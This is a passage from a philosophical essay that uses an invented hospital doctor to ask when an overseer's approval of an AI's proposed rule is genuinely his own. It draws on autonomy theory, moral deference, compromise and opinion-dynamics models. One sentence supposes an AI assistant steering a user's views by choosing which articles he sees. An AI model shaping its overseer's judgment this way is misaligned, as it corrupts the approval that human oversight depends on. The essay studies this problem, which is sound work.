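None of Hugh's four histories comes close to meeting Mele's condition for an attitude that isn't a person's own. In one, Hugh assessed the survival figures. In another, he thought about the argument. In a third, he had reasons for trusting the senior doctor and could stop trusting her. Even in the career history, he reasoned competently about his prospects. But Mele describes only one way an attitude can fail to be a person's own, so the fact that Hugh's histories don't meet the condition doesn't show that the 56 is his.

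If we dropped the requirement that the person be unable to shed the attitude, all bypassing would count as a threat. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, explains that this would rule out too much of ordinary life, because many everyday influences may change our attitudes without engaging our reasoning. He discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl a resistible urge to snack about once a day. Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly nine times in all. He seems just as responsible for those snacks as he would be if the urges had arisen normally.

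Carl's case is about moral responsibility, and the standard it suggests may be too lenient for an AI that compares a number with a cut-off. A small influence that does no damage to Hugh's autonomy can still decide what happens to the patients. Suppose that the warm room and friendly colleagues added seven points to his rating without his noticing. He could easily shed the effect, and he is still answerable for what he said. But without those seven points he would have said 49, and the AI would have left the present rule in place.

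Weimer's main objection to historical tests is that they neglect what happens after a desire is formed. He takes from Mele the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and decides to stop, but she can't. Her desire for heroin began autonomously, but she can no longer get rid of it. Weimer adds the case of Beth, who has the willpower to quit but can't think rationally about whether she should, because of the drug. But being unable to give something up isn't always a failure of autonomy. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and we don't usually conclude that his convictions weren't his own.

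Weimer thinks the person must still be able to respond to important new information. They must be disposed to review an attitude rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to change the attitude if the review goes against it. Weimer draws part of this from the philosopher Richard Arneson. One of Weimer's variations on Alice's story fits Hugh's trust in the senior doctor rather well. Alice decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to, because she trusts his judgment more than her own. That arrangement can be autonomous, but she must be able to see that it needs reconsidering if she learns that he has become an addict himself or is planning to use her addiction against her in a custody battle.

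So Hugh can rely on the senior doctor and still control his judgment, provided he would notice a reason to stop relying on her. If his 56 wouldn't change at all when he learned that she had designed the rule and that her next grant depended on it, then his judgment is no longer under his control in the way Weimer requires. Whether taking her word gives Hugh a moral judgment at all is a separate question.

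### The overseer who always gives way

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife has been a difficult case for these theories. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does she counts them as less important than his. She is quite happy to do this. The philosopher Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to pass Frankfurt's test, because she identifies wholeheartedly with her wish to defer.

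A deferential overseer could pass the test just as easily. Suppose Hugh has adopted the senior doctor's view on every question for twenty years and wants to keep doing so. If we showed him the recording, he would object to nothing in it. As far as we know, nobody has bypassed his reasoning. Yet an AI built to follow Hugh would in effect be following the senior doctor.

Some defenders of procedural theories accept that such a person can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman, for example, argues that a preference for a subservient role can reflect what someone most deeply cares about, and that it then meets the threshold for autonomy. She adds that people with such preferences are less autonomous than those who reject the norms behind them. She wants to avoid a theory on which only approved ways of life can be autonomous. That is a good reason for caution when judging how people live, but it is less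 persuasive for deciding whose judgment a system is following.

Westlund proposes instead that people are autonomous about a commitment that guides their actions only if they are disposed to answer for it when others, real or imagined, challenge it. They needn't be convinced by the challengers or hold any particular values. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to consider and answer other people's criticisms, and only she is autonomous in Westlund's sense. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail this condition, because any answers she gave would be governed by her husband's reasons.

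We can test this by asking Hugh why he said 56. In the data history, he can point to the figures and explain why they changed his mind. In the fairness history, he can give the argument and respond to objections. In the senior history, he can't explain why the rule is right, but he may be able to defend his trust: she has been right before about similar rules, and she has nothing to gain from this one. If all he can say is "ask her", he fails the test. In the career history, he would probably invent some merits for the rule. He might admit to a friend that he was thinking of the panel, but then he would be answering for his ambition rather than defending a judgment that the rule deserves 56.

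Critics say that Westlund's condition is also too weak. Benson's student may be ready to explain why appearance matters, and people who have fully embraced oppressive norms often defend them confidently. Westlund accepts that people can autonomously hold commitments that subordinate them, and she thinks it problematic to assume from their position alone that they lack autonomy. A more practical worry is that answering for a view takes some fluency. A quiet doctor with a sound judgment might do badly under questioning, and a glib one could defend a number he picked at random.

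Marina Oshana locates the problem entirely outside the person's mind. She thinks an autonomous person needs actual power and authority over the choices that shape their life. A contented slave who freely chose slavery lacks this, however sincerely he endorses his condition, because he is at the mercy of a master even if the master never punishes him. In Oshana's view, the Deferential Wife loses her autonomy because she is actually subordinate to her husband, whether or not she wants to be. By contrast, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, because he now has control over his life.

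Oshana's account concerns a person's life as a whole, and a hospital doctor hoping for promotion is much freer than a slave. Applied to a single verdict, her idea would be that Hugh must have real power to say no. The answer would then be the same in all four histories, because it depends on Hugh's position and not on what persuaded him. If the hospital would dismiss any overseer who blocked the rule, then even the Hugh who read the survival figures could not safely have given a 30 instead of his 56. His reasons might be excellent, but others could learn little from his approval.

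Several philosophers object that Oshana's theory builds an ideal of equality into the definition of autonomy, and that it is disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman in a traditional marriage that her choices aren't her own. Others reply that saying someone lacks autonomy needn't express disrespect. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Oshana's conditions belong to self-determination, the opportunity to make and carry out important decisions. Reflective skills belong to self-governance, and answerability belongs to self-authorisation, which means regarding oneself as entitled to decide. On this view, Hugh could reason well and defend his 56 well without having been free to say anything else. That seems to describe him better than a simple yes or no, although it doesn't settle how much of each dimension he needs.

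### When other people make a judgment more one's own

Other people can threaten a person's autonomy, but they also give people the abilities that autonomy requires, since children learn to reason and to trust their own judgment from parents, teachers and friends. Christman (2022) argues in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation* that people often help to establish or re-establish one another's autonomy. Discussions of respect for autonomy usually assume instead that the person showing respect has no effect on whether the other is autonomous. One of Christman's examples is a therapist who helps trauma victims govern their own lives again. The therapist can't just defer to the client's settled values, because part of the work is helping the client to hold values autonomously. But it would still be wrong for a helper to impose her own view of a decent life.

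The same can happen on a smaller scale in a meeting. Suppose a former chief told Hugh for years that his instincts about patients were sentimental, and Hugh learned to keep quiet about them. His original rating of 30 was the chief's opinion of life-expectancy forecasts, which Hugh had never examined. Then a colleague asks what he has seen on his own ward, takes the answer seriously, and asks what he makes of it. Hugh thinks it through for the first time and arrives at 56. The discussion moved his rating a long way towards his colleagues' 80, but the 56 is more his own than the 30 was. Hugh might instead have kept his 30 after the same conversation, but for reasons he had now examined.

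This undermines any rule that treats a judgment as less a person's own the more others influenced it, since a discussion can move people towards judgments of their own as well as away from them. But a colleague who helps Hugh find his own view is also well placed to introduce hers without his noticing. One sign of which she was doing is whether she would have considered the conversation a success if he had ended up at 20.

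*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs that AI systems disempower their users, makes similar distinctions in its instructions for marking conversations. The rubric excludes several kinds of influence from what it calls value judgment distortion. One is genuine moral learning, in which the user thinks about the AI's perspective, integrates it, and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. Another is helping a user articulate values they already held. A third is correcting a factual misunderstanding, if the user's values then adjust naturally. Hugh's data and fairness histories fit these exclusions closely. But the description of moral learning relies partly on the user's feeling that the new view represents their values, and a successfully manipulated user would feel the same way.

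### Learning to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment, asks the slightly different question of when a change in someone's values is legitimate. By this she means that the change came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better. She sets the outcome aside because a change in values also changes the standard a person would use to assess it, so it isn't clear whether to judge the change by the old values or the new ones.

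She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring at first, but his friend loves it and he suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members appreciate it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommendation algorithm shows Finley one video after another, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

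Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. She judges a change by how far the person determined the process themselves and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct what followed. Finley's case falls between the two. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the platform's commercial incentives and compulsive pull made it harder to stop and reflect.

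The fairness history is the only one of Hugh's that clearly involves a change in values. He thought an argument through for himself and came to weigh the claims of old and young patients differently. Whether he could have corrected course depends on how the meeting ran. His position was like Daniel's if he was free to ask for a night to think, but less so if the chair wanted a rating by noon and three people were waiting for him to agree. If an AI assistant had spent the previous month choosing which articles about bed allocation he saw, he would have been in Finley's position before the meeting began.

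Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point. She concedes that legitimacy may come in degrees and that self-determination doesn't settle every case. She wants to test the account against parenting and education, where it is hard to see how a child could direct the process. One critic objected that some worthwhile changes might require giving up the ability to turn back, as when someone crosses a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann saw some merit in this objection. She also grants that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, such as turning everyone against war with a magic button. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

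Another critic observed that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group. At first they only act as if they hold the values, but in time they come to hold them. Nobody chooses this very deliberately, and most of us don't regard it as brainwashing. Junior doctors become senior ones in much the same way. Under an account that ruled out all such changes, few of Hugh's professional values would count as his own.

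In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that kept the fairness argument from Hugh to preserve his original 30 would be preventing a legitimate change.

### Where the tests agree

The theories mostly agree that Hugh's 56 is his own in both the data and fairness histories, as long as his colleagues were honest and he was free to say no. This agreement is substantial because in both histories he would not have reached 56 that day without other people.

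The tests give different results for the senior and career histories, partly because they depend on different facts. Frankfurt's test depends on Hugh's present attitude to his own motives, and Oshana's on what would happen to him if he refused. Dworkin's and Mele's depend on what his colleagues actually did. Christman's depends on how Hugh would respond to a full account of the meeting, and Westlund's on how he would respond to someone who challenged him. The table's career column covers only Hugh's choice to say 56, since he does not hold the judgment that the number represents.

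| Test | Data history | Fairness history | Senior history | Career history (the choice to say 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: he wants this motive to move him | Own | Own | Own, if he is content to act on trust | Own if he is at ease with his ambition, otherwise not |
| Dworkin: he identifies with the motive, free of undue influence | Own, if the figures are honest | Own | Own, unless she pressured him | Not own if the remark was a threat; may be own if it was only news |
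| Christman: he would not feel alienated on learning how it arose | Own | Own | Own, unless he is dismayed at how fast he gave way | Probably not own, though a contented careerist would pass |
| Mele: no bypassing left him with an attitude he cannot shed | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Westlund: he is ready to answer for it | Own | Own | Own, if he can defend trusting her | Not own if he would hide his reason |
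| Oshana, scaled down: he has real power to say no | Depends on his position | Depends on his position | Depends on his position | Depends on his position |
| Ammann: he directed the change and could have corrected course | Little or no change in values | Legitimate, if he could have taken more time | Little or no change in values | No change in values |

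## Did the overseer change their mind, take someone's word, or accept a compromise?

Hugh's yes can be his own choice even if he doesn't think the bed rule is a good one. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) note that a woman might decide to work on an essay because it has a deadline, because she would otherwise let down her co-author, or because she believes the world needs it. Hugh could have just as many reasons for his 56. For an AI that acts on his approval, they fall into four groups.

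- In conviction, Hugh thinks the rule is right on grounds that he accepts himself, as in the data and fairness histories. He can usually defend the rule.
- In deference, he thinks the rule is right because someone he trusts thinks so, as in the senior history. He can defend his trust in the senior doctor, but not the rule itself.
- In compromise, he would prefer something else but thinks the AI should go ahead, because his colleagues won't agree to anything he likes better and the hospital needs a rule that they will all apply. He can defend the settlement, though not the rule on its own merits.
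- In compliance, he doesn't think the AI should go ahead but says yes anyway, as in the career history. He has no defence of the rule that he believes.

It also helps to ask what would bring Hugh's rating down again. If he had deferred to the senior doctor, he would change his mind when she changed hers, but if he had been convinced, he might only become less sure. If he had compromised, he would go back to 30 when his colleagues lost interest in the rule. If he had complied, he would go back to 30 as soon as the promotions panel had met.

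### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Hugh can take a colleague's word that it is raining, but it seems odd for him simply to believe her when she says that a rule for rationing beds is just. Sarah McGrath discussed this problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). People defer to experts in many fields without embarrassment, and if morality is relevantly like those fields, it is hard to see why moral deference should look suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion to a more general one about deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. If that is right, whether Hugh can reasonably defer to the senior doctor depends largely on whether twenty years of good medicine have made that doctor a better judge of fairness than he is.

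The puzzle concerns pure deference. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls deference impure when one person relies on another only because the other has much more non-moral information. If Hugh trusted the senior doctor only about survival rates, there would be little to worry about. But her claim that the rule is right combines a view about how well doctors can forecast survival with a view about what the young and the old deserve. Hugh may not know which of these views he is taking on trust.

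Alison Hills thinks the trouble with pure deference is a lack of understanding. In her best-known example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she talks to a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, and Hills thinks people need such understanding to be virtuous and to act for the right reasons. Brick (2024) later turned the example into an experiment in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*.

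Someone who understands a moral judgment can do more than repeat it. According to Lee, Robson and Sinclair's *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, a person who understood why euthanasia is permissible in some cases could say how those cases differ from ones where it isn't. To show similar understanding, Hugh would have to say why expected years of life should decide who gets a bed but perhaps not who gets pain relief.

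Hearing a reason from someone else may not be enough to make the verdict the overseer's own. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) describe someone who knows that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now, but doesn't understand why it does so despite the reasons against striking. That person couldn't decide a slightly different case without asking their source again. Hugh might likewise repeat that old patients have already lived long lives, but not see why that should outweigh an old patient's need.

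This affects how well an AI can predict what Hugh will say next. If he understands why the rule is fair, his reasons help the AI predict how he would rate a plan to allot operating slots the same way. If he took the senior doctor's word, the AI would have to predict how she would rate it.

A lack of understanding may be temporary, though. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that believing a reliable adviser doesn't reduce anyone's understanding, and that it is probably easier to reach understanding from knowledge than from ignorance. Hugh might take the senior doctor's word on Monday and see for himself by Friday why she was right. He would then have moved from deference to conviction while his rating stayed at 56. As Fileva notes, his belief would now rest on his own grasp of the reasons, so it could survive the doctor changing her mind.

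Fileva has a more serious objection to Hills's account. People often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain. For example, they judge versions of the trolley problem differently and struggle to say what the relevant difference is, but few philosophers think it improper to rely on such intuitions. So if Hugh strongly feels that the rule is fair, he might be no more able to explain his verdict than if he were deferring. His verdict would still be a conviction, because it depends on his own sense of the case.

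### When deferring is the responsible thing to do

David Enoch defends moral deference, though he grants that there is something fishy about it. In *Moral Deference* he argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. Suppose Hugh has good evidence that he misjudges 30 per cent of rules like this one and that the senior doctor misjudges 10 per cent. If he follows his own opinion instead of deferring, he triples the risk of a bad rule, which would harm the patients.

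One can accept this and still think something is missing. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers any moral question. He points out that deferring might almost always be the right thing to do and still be worse than reaching the same knowledge oneself. Fileva defends a presumption against moral deference that good reasons can overturn. High stakes are one such reason, and the stakes are surely high in a rule about who gets a hospital bed.

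Jones and Schroeter argue that groups sometimes can't deliberate well unless their members defer a little. They describe a committee hiring a philosopher, which has agreed to look for philosophical excellence. The Dean can't follow the philosophers' arguments for their preferred candidate, so he falls back on the standards of his own field and threatens to block the appointment. He thinks he is being conscientious, but the philosophers think he trusts himself too much. Jones and Schroeter say that if he had trusted them, he could have supported the candidate for the reason they gave, even though he knew it only second-hand. They add that moral competence may be patchy, so someone who understands justice in public life may not understand it in the family. An overseer can therefore go wrong by believing only what he can see for himself, or by assuming that a fine clinician must be a fine judge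 of fairness.

These arguments support Hugh's decision to defer, but they don't show that the AI gets what it asked him for. In a footnote, Fileva imagines that a journal asks her to review a manuscript and that a second reviewer is in a better position to judge it. She would probably be more accurate if she adopted the second reviewer's verdict, but doing so would generally be inappropriate, because the editor wanted two opinions and would get the same one twice. An AI built to follow Hugh in particular is in much the same position as the editor. If the hospital had only wanted the best judge of bed rules, it could have made the senior doctor the overseer.

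Hugh could also learn from his colleagues' opinions without adopting them. Lee and colleagues imagine a diner who quickly works out that her share of the bill is £17.88, then hears that nine equally competent diners all make it £17.99. It would be strange if she didn't become less sure of her sum. Lee and colleagues argue that several leading objections to moral deference allow the same response in ethics, because a person who loses confidence in a moral judgment, or suspends it, hasn't taken a new one on trust. On this view, three ratings of 80 could properly make Hugh doubt his 30, or even suspend judgment, but he would need something more to approve.

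### Is someone who defers being true to themselves?

In *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, Mogensen (2015) rejects the earlier explanations of why moral deference seems wrong. He thinks it seems wrong because it conflicts with our ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself. He doubts that this ideal survives scrutiny, so he doesn't take the conflict as a strong reason to avoid deferring. But if people do see deference this way, they already treat a moral view someone took on trust as less that person's own.

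Brick calls this explanation the Authenticity Hypothesis and ran two studies to test it. In the first, 451 US residents each read one of two versions of Eleanor's story. In both, a friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. In one she simply believes her friend, and in the other she thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion. Participants then used five-point scales to rate how they felt about Eleanor and whether she was being true to herself.

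Participants rated the deferring Eleanor 2.50 on average for being true to herself, compared with 3.82 for the Eleanor who thought it through. Their feelings about her averaged 2.86 and 3.60, respectively. Both gaps are large, at 1.17 and 0.83 standard deviations. Brick estimated that the authenticity ratings accounted for 0.53 points of the gap in feelings, which was about 0.72 points after allowing for participants' own views about meat.

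The second study recruited 901 people and used seven-point scales, with 4 as neutral. It added two stories about cooking, in which Eleanor's friend tells her that meat cooks best on a searing pan, and she either believes it or looks into it herself.

| Eleanor's question | What she does | True to herself | Feelings about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is eating meat wrong? | Thinks it through | 5.09 | 4.81 |
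| Is eating meat wrong? | Takes her friend's word | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| How should she cook meat? | Looks into it | 5.60 | 4.94 |
| How should she cook meat? | Takes her friend's word | 4.85 | 4.94 |

Deferring about cooking also made Eleanor seem less true to herself, which Brick found somewhat surprising. But participants thought no worse of her, and her rating for being true to herself stayed above neutral. It fell below neutral only when she deferred on the moral question.

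Eleanor hears her friend's opinion in every version, so participants weren't objecting to outside influence itself. When two people heard the same opinion and reached the same conclusion, participants distinguished between them by what each did in between. The fairness and senior histories differ in the same way.

Brick acknowledges that the studies used a narrow range of scenarios. In the story about eating meat, Eleanor defers to her friend "rather than thinking further", but the cooking story includes no such detail, so some of the difference in results may reflect disapproval of people who don't bother to think. Brick also measured perceived authenticity rather than manipulating it, so people may have rated Eleanor as less authentic because they already disliked what she did.

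The studies also can't show whether deferring really is inauthentic, and Brick isn't sure which idea of authenticity participants had in mind. They may have suspected Eleanor of posing, which means passing off other people's opinions as the product of one's own competence, or caring more about others' opinions than about one's own values. Hugh would be doing something similar if he entered 56 and let the AI treat it as his own assessment of the rule. He could avoid this by saying that he was relying on the senior doctor's word.

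### Choosing whom to trust

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to political arrangements that demand "blind deference" from citizens, by which she means deference to people they have no control over. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, agrees that such control matters in a democracy but thinks deference need not be blind without it. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because the passenger judges that the evacuation needs coordinating and that the captain can do it. For Goodin, deference isn't blind if it rests on a person's own critical assessment of how well the other's values and beliefs match theirs. Someone who defers in this way is in an important sense "making their judgement your own".

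If Goodin is right, Hugh's approval in the senior history may be as good as approval from conviction, because he has known the doctor for twenty years and decided for himself that her opinion was worth following. But he may have chosen badly, and how he went wrong would matter.

Suppose Hugh looked into her record, asked whether she had any stake in the rule, and found nothing because she had hidden her shares in a company that would profit from it. He assessed her properly, so Goodin's condition seems to be met even though she deceived him. Relying on her was his decision, although he would surely take back his 56 if he found out. Suppose instead that he trusted her because she is senior and sounds sure of herself. He chose her freely but never assessed her, so his deference is blind on Goodin's account too.

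A third version of Hugh is a harder case for Goodin. He has assessed the doctor carefully and knows she is nearly always right about treatments. But she cares only about the total number of years the hospital saves, whereas he thinks every patient has an equal claim to a bed. They have never discussed this, and he can't tell it from her clinical record. He has used his own critical judgment at length, but on her clinical skill, when he needed to examine her values. His 56 now reflects a value he rejects, and it would be strange to call her judgment of the rule his own.

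Goodin could answer that this Hugh never assessed whether the senior doctor's values match his, so he doesn't meet the condition. That is fair, but it makes the condition much more demanding, because people usually trust advisers for their competence and take the match in values for granted. The answer also suggests that Goodin's phrase conflates owning the decision to rely on someone with owning that person's view. A man who carefully chooses a financial adviser is responsible for the choice, but he doesn't thereby hold the adviser's opinions about bonds. Similarly, Hugh can own his decision to rely on the senior doctor without owning her view of the rule.

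Goodin adds that reasons for trusting someone, however good, don't justify demanding deference from a person who isn't persuaded by them. A colleague acting on Hugh's behalf may think he ought to trust the senior doctor. She can try to persuade him, but she can't enter the doctor's rating under Hugh's name.

### Settling for a rule one doesn't favour

Now suppose nobody in the meeting persuades anybody. At six o'clock Hugh would still rate the rule 30 and his colleagues would still rate it 80, but he agrees to enter 56 so they can all go home.

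People often accept compromises in good faith. De Kenessey's *Joint Practical Deliberation* (2017) describes two friends shopping for a barbecue. One wants four packets of bread rolls, the other wants two, and they settle on three. Neither believes three is the right number, but both would rather buy three than keep arguing, so each can sincerely accept it as the best decision for them to make together.

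Hugh could accept the bed rule in the same spirit. He may believe that patients do better when all the doctors in a hospital apply one imperfect rule than when each follows a private one. If he therefore judges that the AI should go ahead, that judgment is his own approval, but it doesn't imply that he thinks the rule is fair.

Three packets of rolls is a compromise between two and four, but a rating of 56, reached by splitting the difference, isn't a compromise between yes and no, because the AI puts the whole rule into effect at 50. Hugh's colleagues get everything they wanted, and he gets nothing. If he only meant to move about halfway towards them, he may not have noticed that he was saying yes. A real compromise would have changed the rule, perhaps by keeping a third of the beds for whoever comes first.

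The answer also depends on whether the overseer is asked to endorse a rule or only to say whether he objects. Goodin observes that Lafont ideally wants citizens to endorse a policy fully, but in practice will accept their finding it reasonable, or even just reasonable enough not to oppose. Hugh might think the bed rule wrong but not unreasonable. He would then tell the AI he had no objection if it asked for objections, but would say no if it asked whether the rule was right.

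People who decide together may begin to count different things as reasons. In *Deciding Together*, Westlund says that co-deliberators jointly accept considerations as reasons that apply to them as a pair or group. Each has individual reasons for accepting something as a "reason-for-us", and it matters to each that these individual reasons reflect mutual concern and not just the other's usefulness. This seems to allow Hugh to accept expected years of life as a reason for the group, out of respect for colleagues who care about it, even though he would give it no weight when deciding alone.

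Philosophers disagree about whether a group's reasons can differ from its members' reasons in this way. Michael Bratman thinks they can. The members of an admissions committee may all commit to giving extra weight to applications from the children of former students, even though some of them see no merit in it. De Kenessey replies that a shared reason must also be a reason for each member, since otherwise people would have to give up their autonomy to act on joint decisions. He compares the committee to three flatmates who draw straws to decide who cleans the toilet. Drawing the short straw gives Anna a reason to clean it only because they had all agreed to abide by the draw. Likewise, the sceptics on the committee have a reason to honour the criteria because they agreed to them.

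Which account is right makes little difference to the AI, because under either one Hugh's yes depends on an understanding with his colleagues, and he would say 30 if they released him from it.

Compromise becomes compliance when Hugh acts on a reason he couldn't offer the others for the decision. De Kenessey requires people who decide together to act in good faith, which means accepting a proposal only if they judge that their shared reasons support it, and Hugh's hope of promotion isn't one of those reasons.

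The chair can also make compliance hard to detect. De Kenessey distinguishes proposals that take effect only if everyone explicitly accepts them from proposals that take effect unless someone challenges them, and he notes that the second kind gives the proposer more power. If the chair says, "We'll put Hugh down for 56 unless he objects," Hugh's silence might mean that he is convinced, that he is tired, or that he feels the reluctance to stand out that psychologists study in conformity experiments.

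### A yes that two of three members reject

A group can also approve a proposal through reasoning that none of its members would call a compromise. Suppose the hospital gives the bed rule to a panel of three people, Agnes, Hugh and Colin. They agree that the hospital should adopt the rule if, and only if, doctors can forecast survival accurately enough and it is fair to favour patients with more years ahead of them. Agnes accepts both conditions. Hugh has seen the survival figures and accepts the forecasts, but still thinks the rule is unfair to the old. Colin thinks the rule would be fair, but doesn't trust the forecasts.

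| | Are the forecasts good enough? | Is it fair to favour more years? | Should the hospital adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugh | Yes | No | No |
| Colin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three accept the forecasts, two accept that the rule is fair, and two reject the rule that follows from those premises. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Pettit's cabinet committee, with its unbalanced budget, faced a version of it. Moen points out in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group in this position fails to give a reason for its decision. If the panel turns the rule down, it can't say why, because it has voted that the forecasts are good enough and that the rule is fair.

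Whether the panel adopts the rule depends on what its members vote on. *The discursive dilemma and public reason* (2006) compares two extreme views of what groups should decide. On the "minimal liberal account", they should decide only what to do and leave their members' reasons private. The panel would then reject the rule by two votes to one. On the "comprehensive deliberative account", groups should decide on the reasons as well. If the panel did so and drew the conclusion that follows, it would adopt the rule, even though Hugh's own answer is still no.

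This case is easy to get wrong because the panel's reasoning is valid and Hugh took part in it. The chair could truthfully tell him that the panel had accepted both premises and then ask him to enter a yes. But the argument gives him a reason to believe the conclusion only if he believes both premises, and he rejects one of them. His yes would express conviction only if he changed his mind about fairness, and deference only if he trusted the two colleagues who outvoted him on that point. If he enters 56 only because the panel arrived at a yes, he is reporting the group's verdict.

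The panel's decision might still belong to Hugh in a weaker sense. Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* argues that citizens can jointly author their democracy's decisions, even though each of them only has a say in those decisions. Hugh may also be a joint author of the panel's decision, and he may have good reasons to abide by it. If the hospital had built its AI to answer to the panel, the panel's approval would be enough. But the AI answers to Hugh, and he said no, so it doesn't have the approval it needs unless he decides for himself that it should act on the panel's yes.

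## How much of the verdict came from other people, and was it facts or values?

Sociologists and statisticians have models for calculating how much of a person's final opinion came from others. For Hugh's 56, the share is a little over half.

### Averaging with and without an anchor

In the simplest model, everyone keeps averaging everyone's ratings:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(k)

Here x_i(k) is person i's rating after k rounds of discussion, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's rating. Each person's weights, including any they give to their own rating, are never negative and add up to 1. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this model in 1974 as a way for experts to agree on probabilities. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure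 social power, meaning how much a person's starting opinion counts toward the group's final opinion.

People in DeGroot's model usually end up agreeing, and people in real groups often don't. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor:

x_i(k+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Here, λ_i is person i's openness to influence, from 0 to 1, and x_i(0) is their starting rating. If λ_i is 1, the person follows DeGroot's rule, and if it is 0, their rating never changes. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes the starting opinion as a kind of prejudice that affects every later step. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported the model. Researchers still use it, for example in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), which combines discussion with feedback from votes.

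Suppose that in each round Hugh puts 0.6 on his colleagues' average rating and 0.4 on his starting 30, while each colleague puts 0.25 on Hugh's rating and 0.75 on a starting 80. The colleagues all behave alike, so we can write c for their rating and h for Hugh's. Once the ratings stop changing,

h = 0.4 × 30 + 0.6c

c = 0.75 × 80 + 0.25h

Putting the second equation into the first gives h = 48 + 0.15h, so h = 48/0.85, or about 56.5. Hugh's starting view has a weight of 0.4/0.85 in that result, which is 47 per cent, and his colleagues' starting views have the other 53 per cent. (For larger groups, the matrix V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ) contains all the shares at once. W is the table of weights, Λ has the λ_i on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.)

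In DeGroot's model with the same weights, Hugh puts the 0.4 on his current rating instead of his original 30, and his colleagues put their 0.75 on their own current ratings. No one then keeps giving weight to their original rating, so all four converge on about 65, an average in which Hugh's original 30 has 29 per cent of the weight.

| Round | Hugh, anchored | Colleagues, anchored | Hugh, no anchor | Colleagues, no anchor |
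|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Settled | 56.5 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Hugh's result depends on his colleagues' openness as well as his own. If they had been as open as he was, giving a weight of 0.6 to his rating and 0.4 to their starting rating of 80, his rating under the anchored model would have ended at about 49, and the AI would have kept the present rule. A verdict can therefore cross the cut-off because other people in the group were stubborn.

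It is also unclear what the settled rating measures. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) presents each person in the anchored model as having a private opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that does. On that reading Hugh still believes 30 while he says 56.5, as in the career history. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe another reading, in which each person chooses the rating that minimises a cost:

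λ_i Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i)² + (1 − λ_i)(x_i − x_i(0))²

The first part grows with the person's distance from the others, and the second grows with their distance from where they began. Hugh's 56.5 would then be the point where he minds standing apart from his colleagues about as much as he minds giving up more of his own view. Someone who has come to agree with the rule and someone who just dislikes arguments could produce the same curve.

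### Does respect commit Hugh to the consensus?

Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, also defend DeGroot's averaging philosophically, as a theory of rational consensus. If they are right, Hugh's respect for the others already commits him to the 65, so the group doesn't impose it on him.

Wagner (1978), in *Consensus through respect*, explains that French's weights measured power, and people might be unaware of them or resent them. In the later theory, people instead grant the weights "freely and consciously" because they respect one another's expertise.

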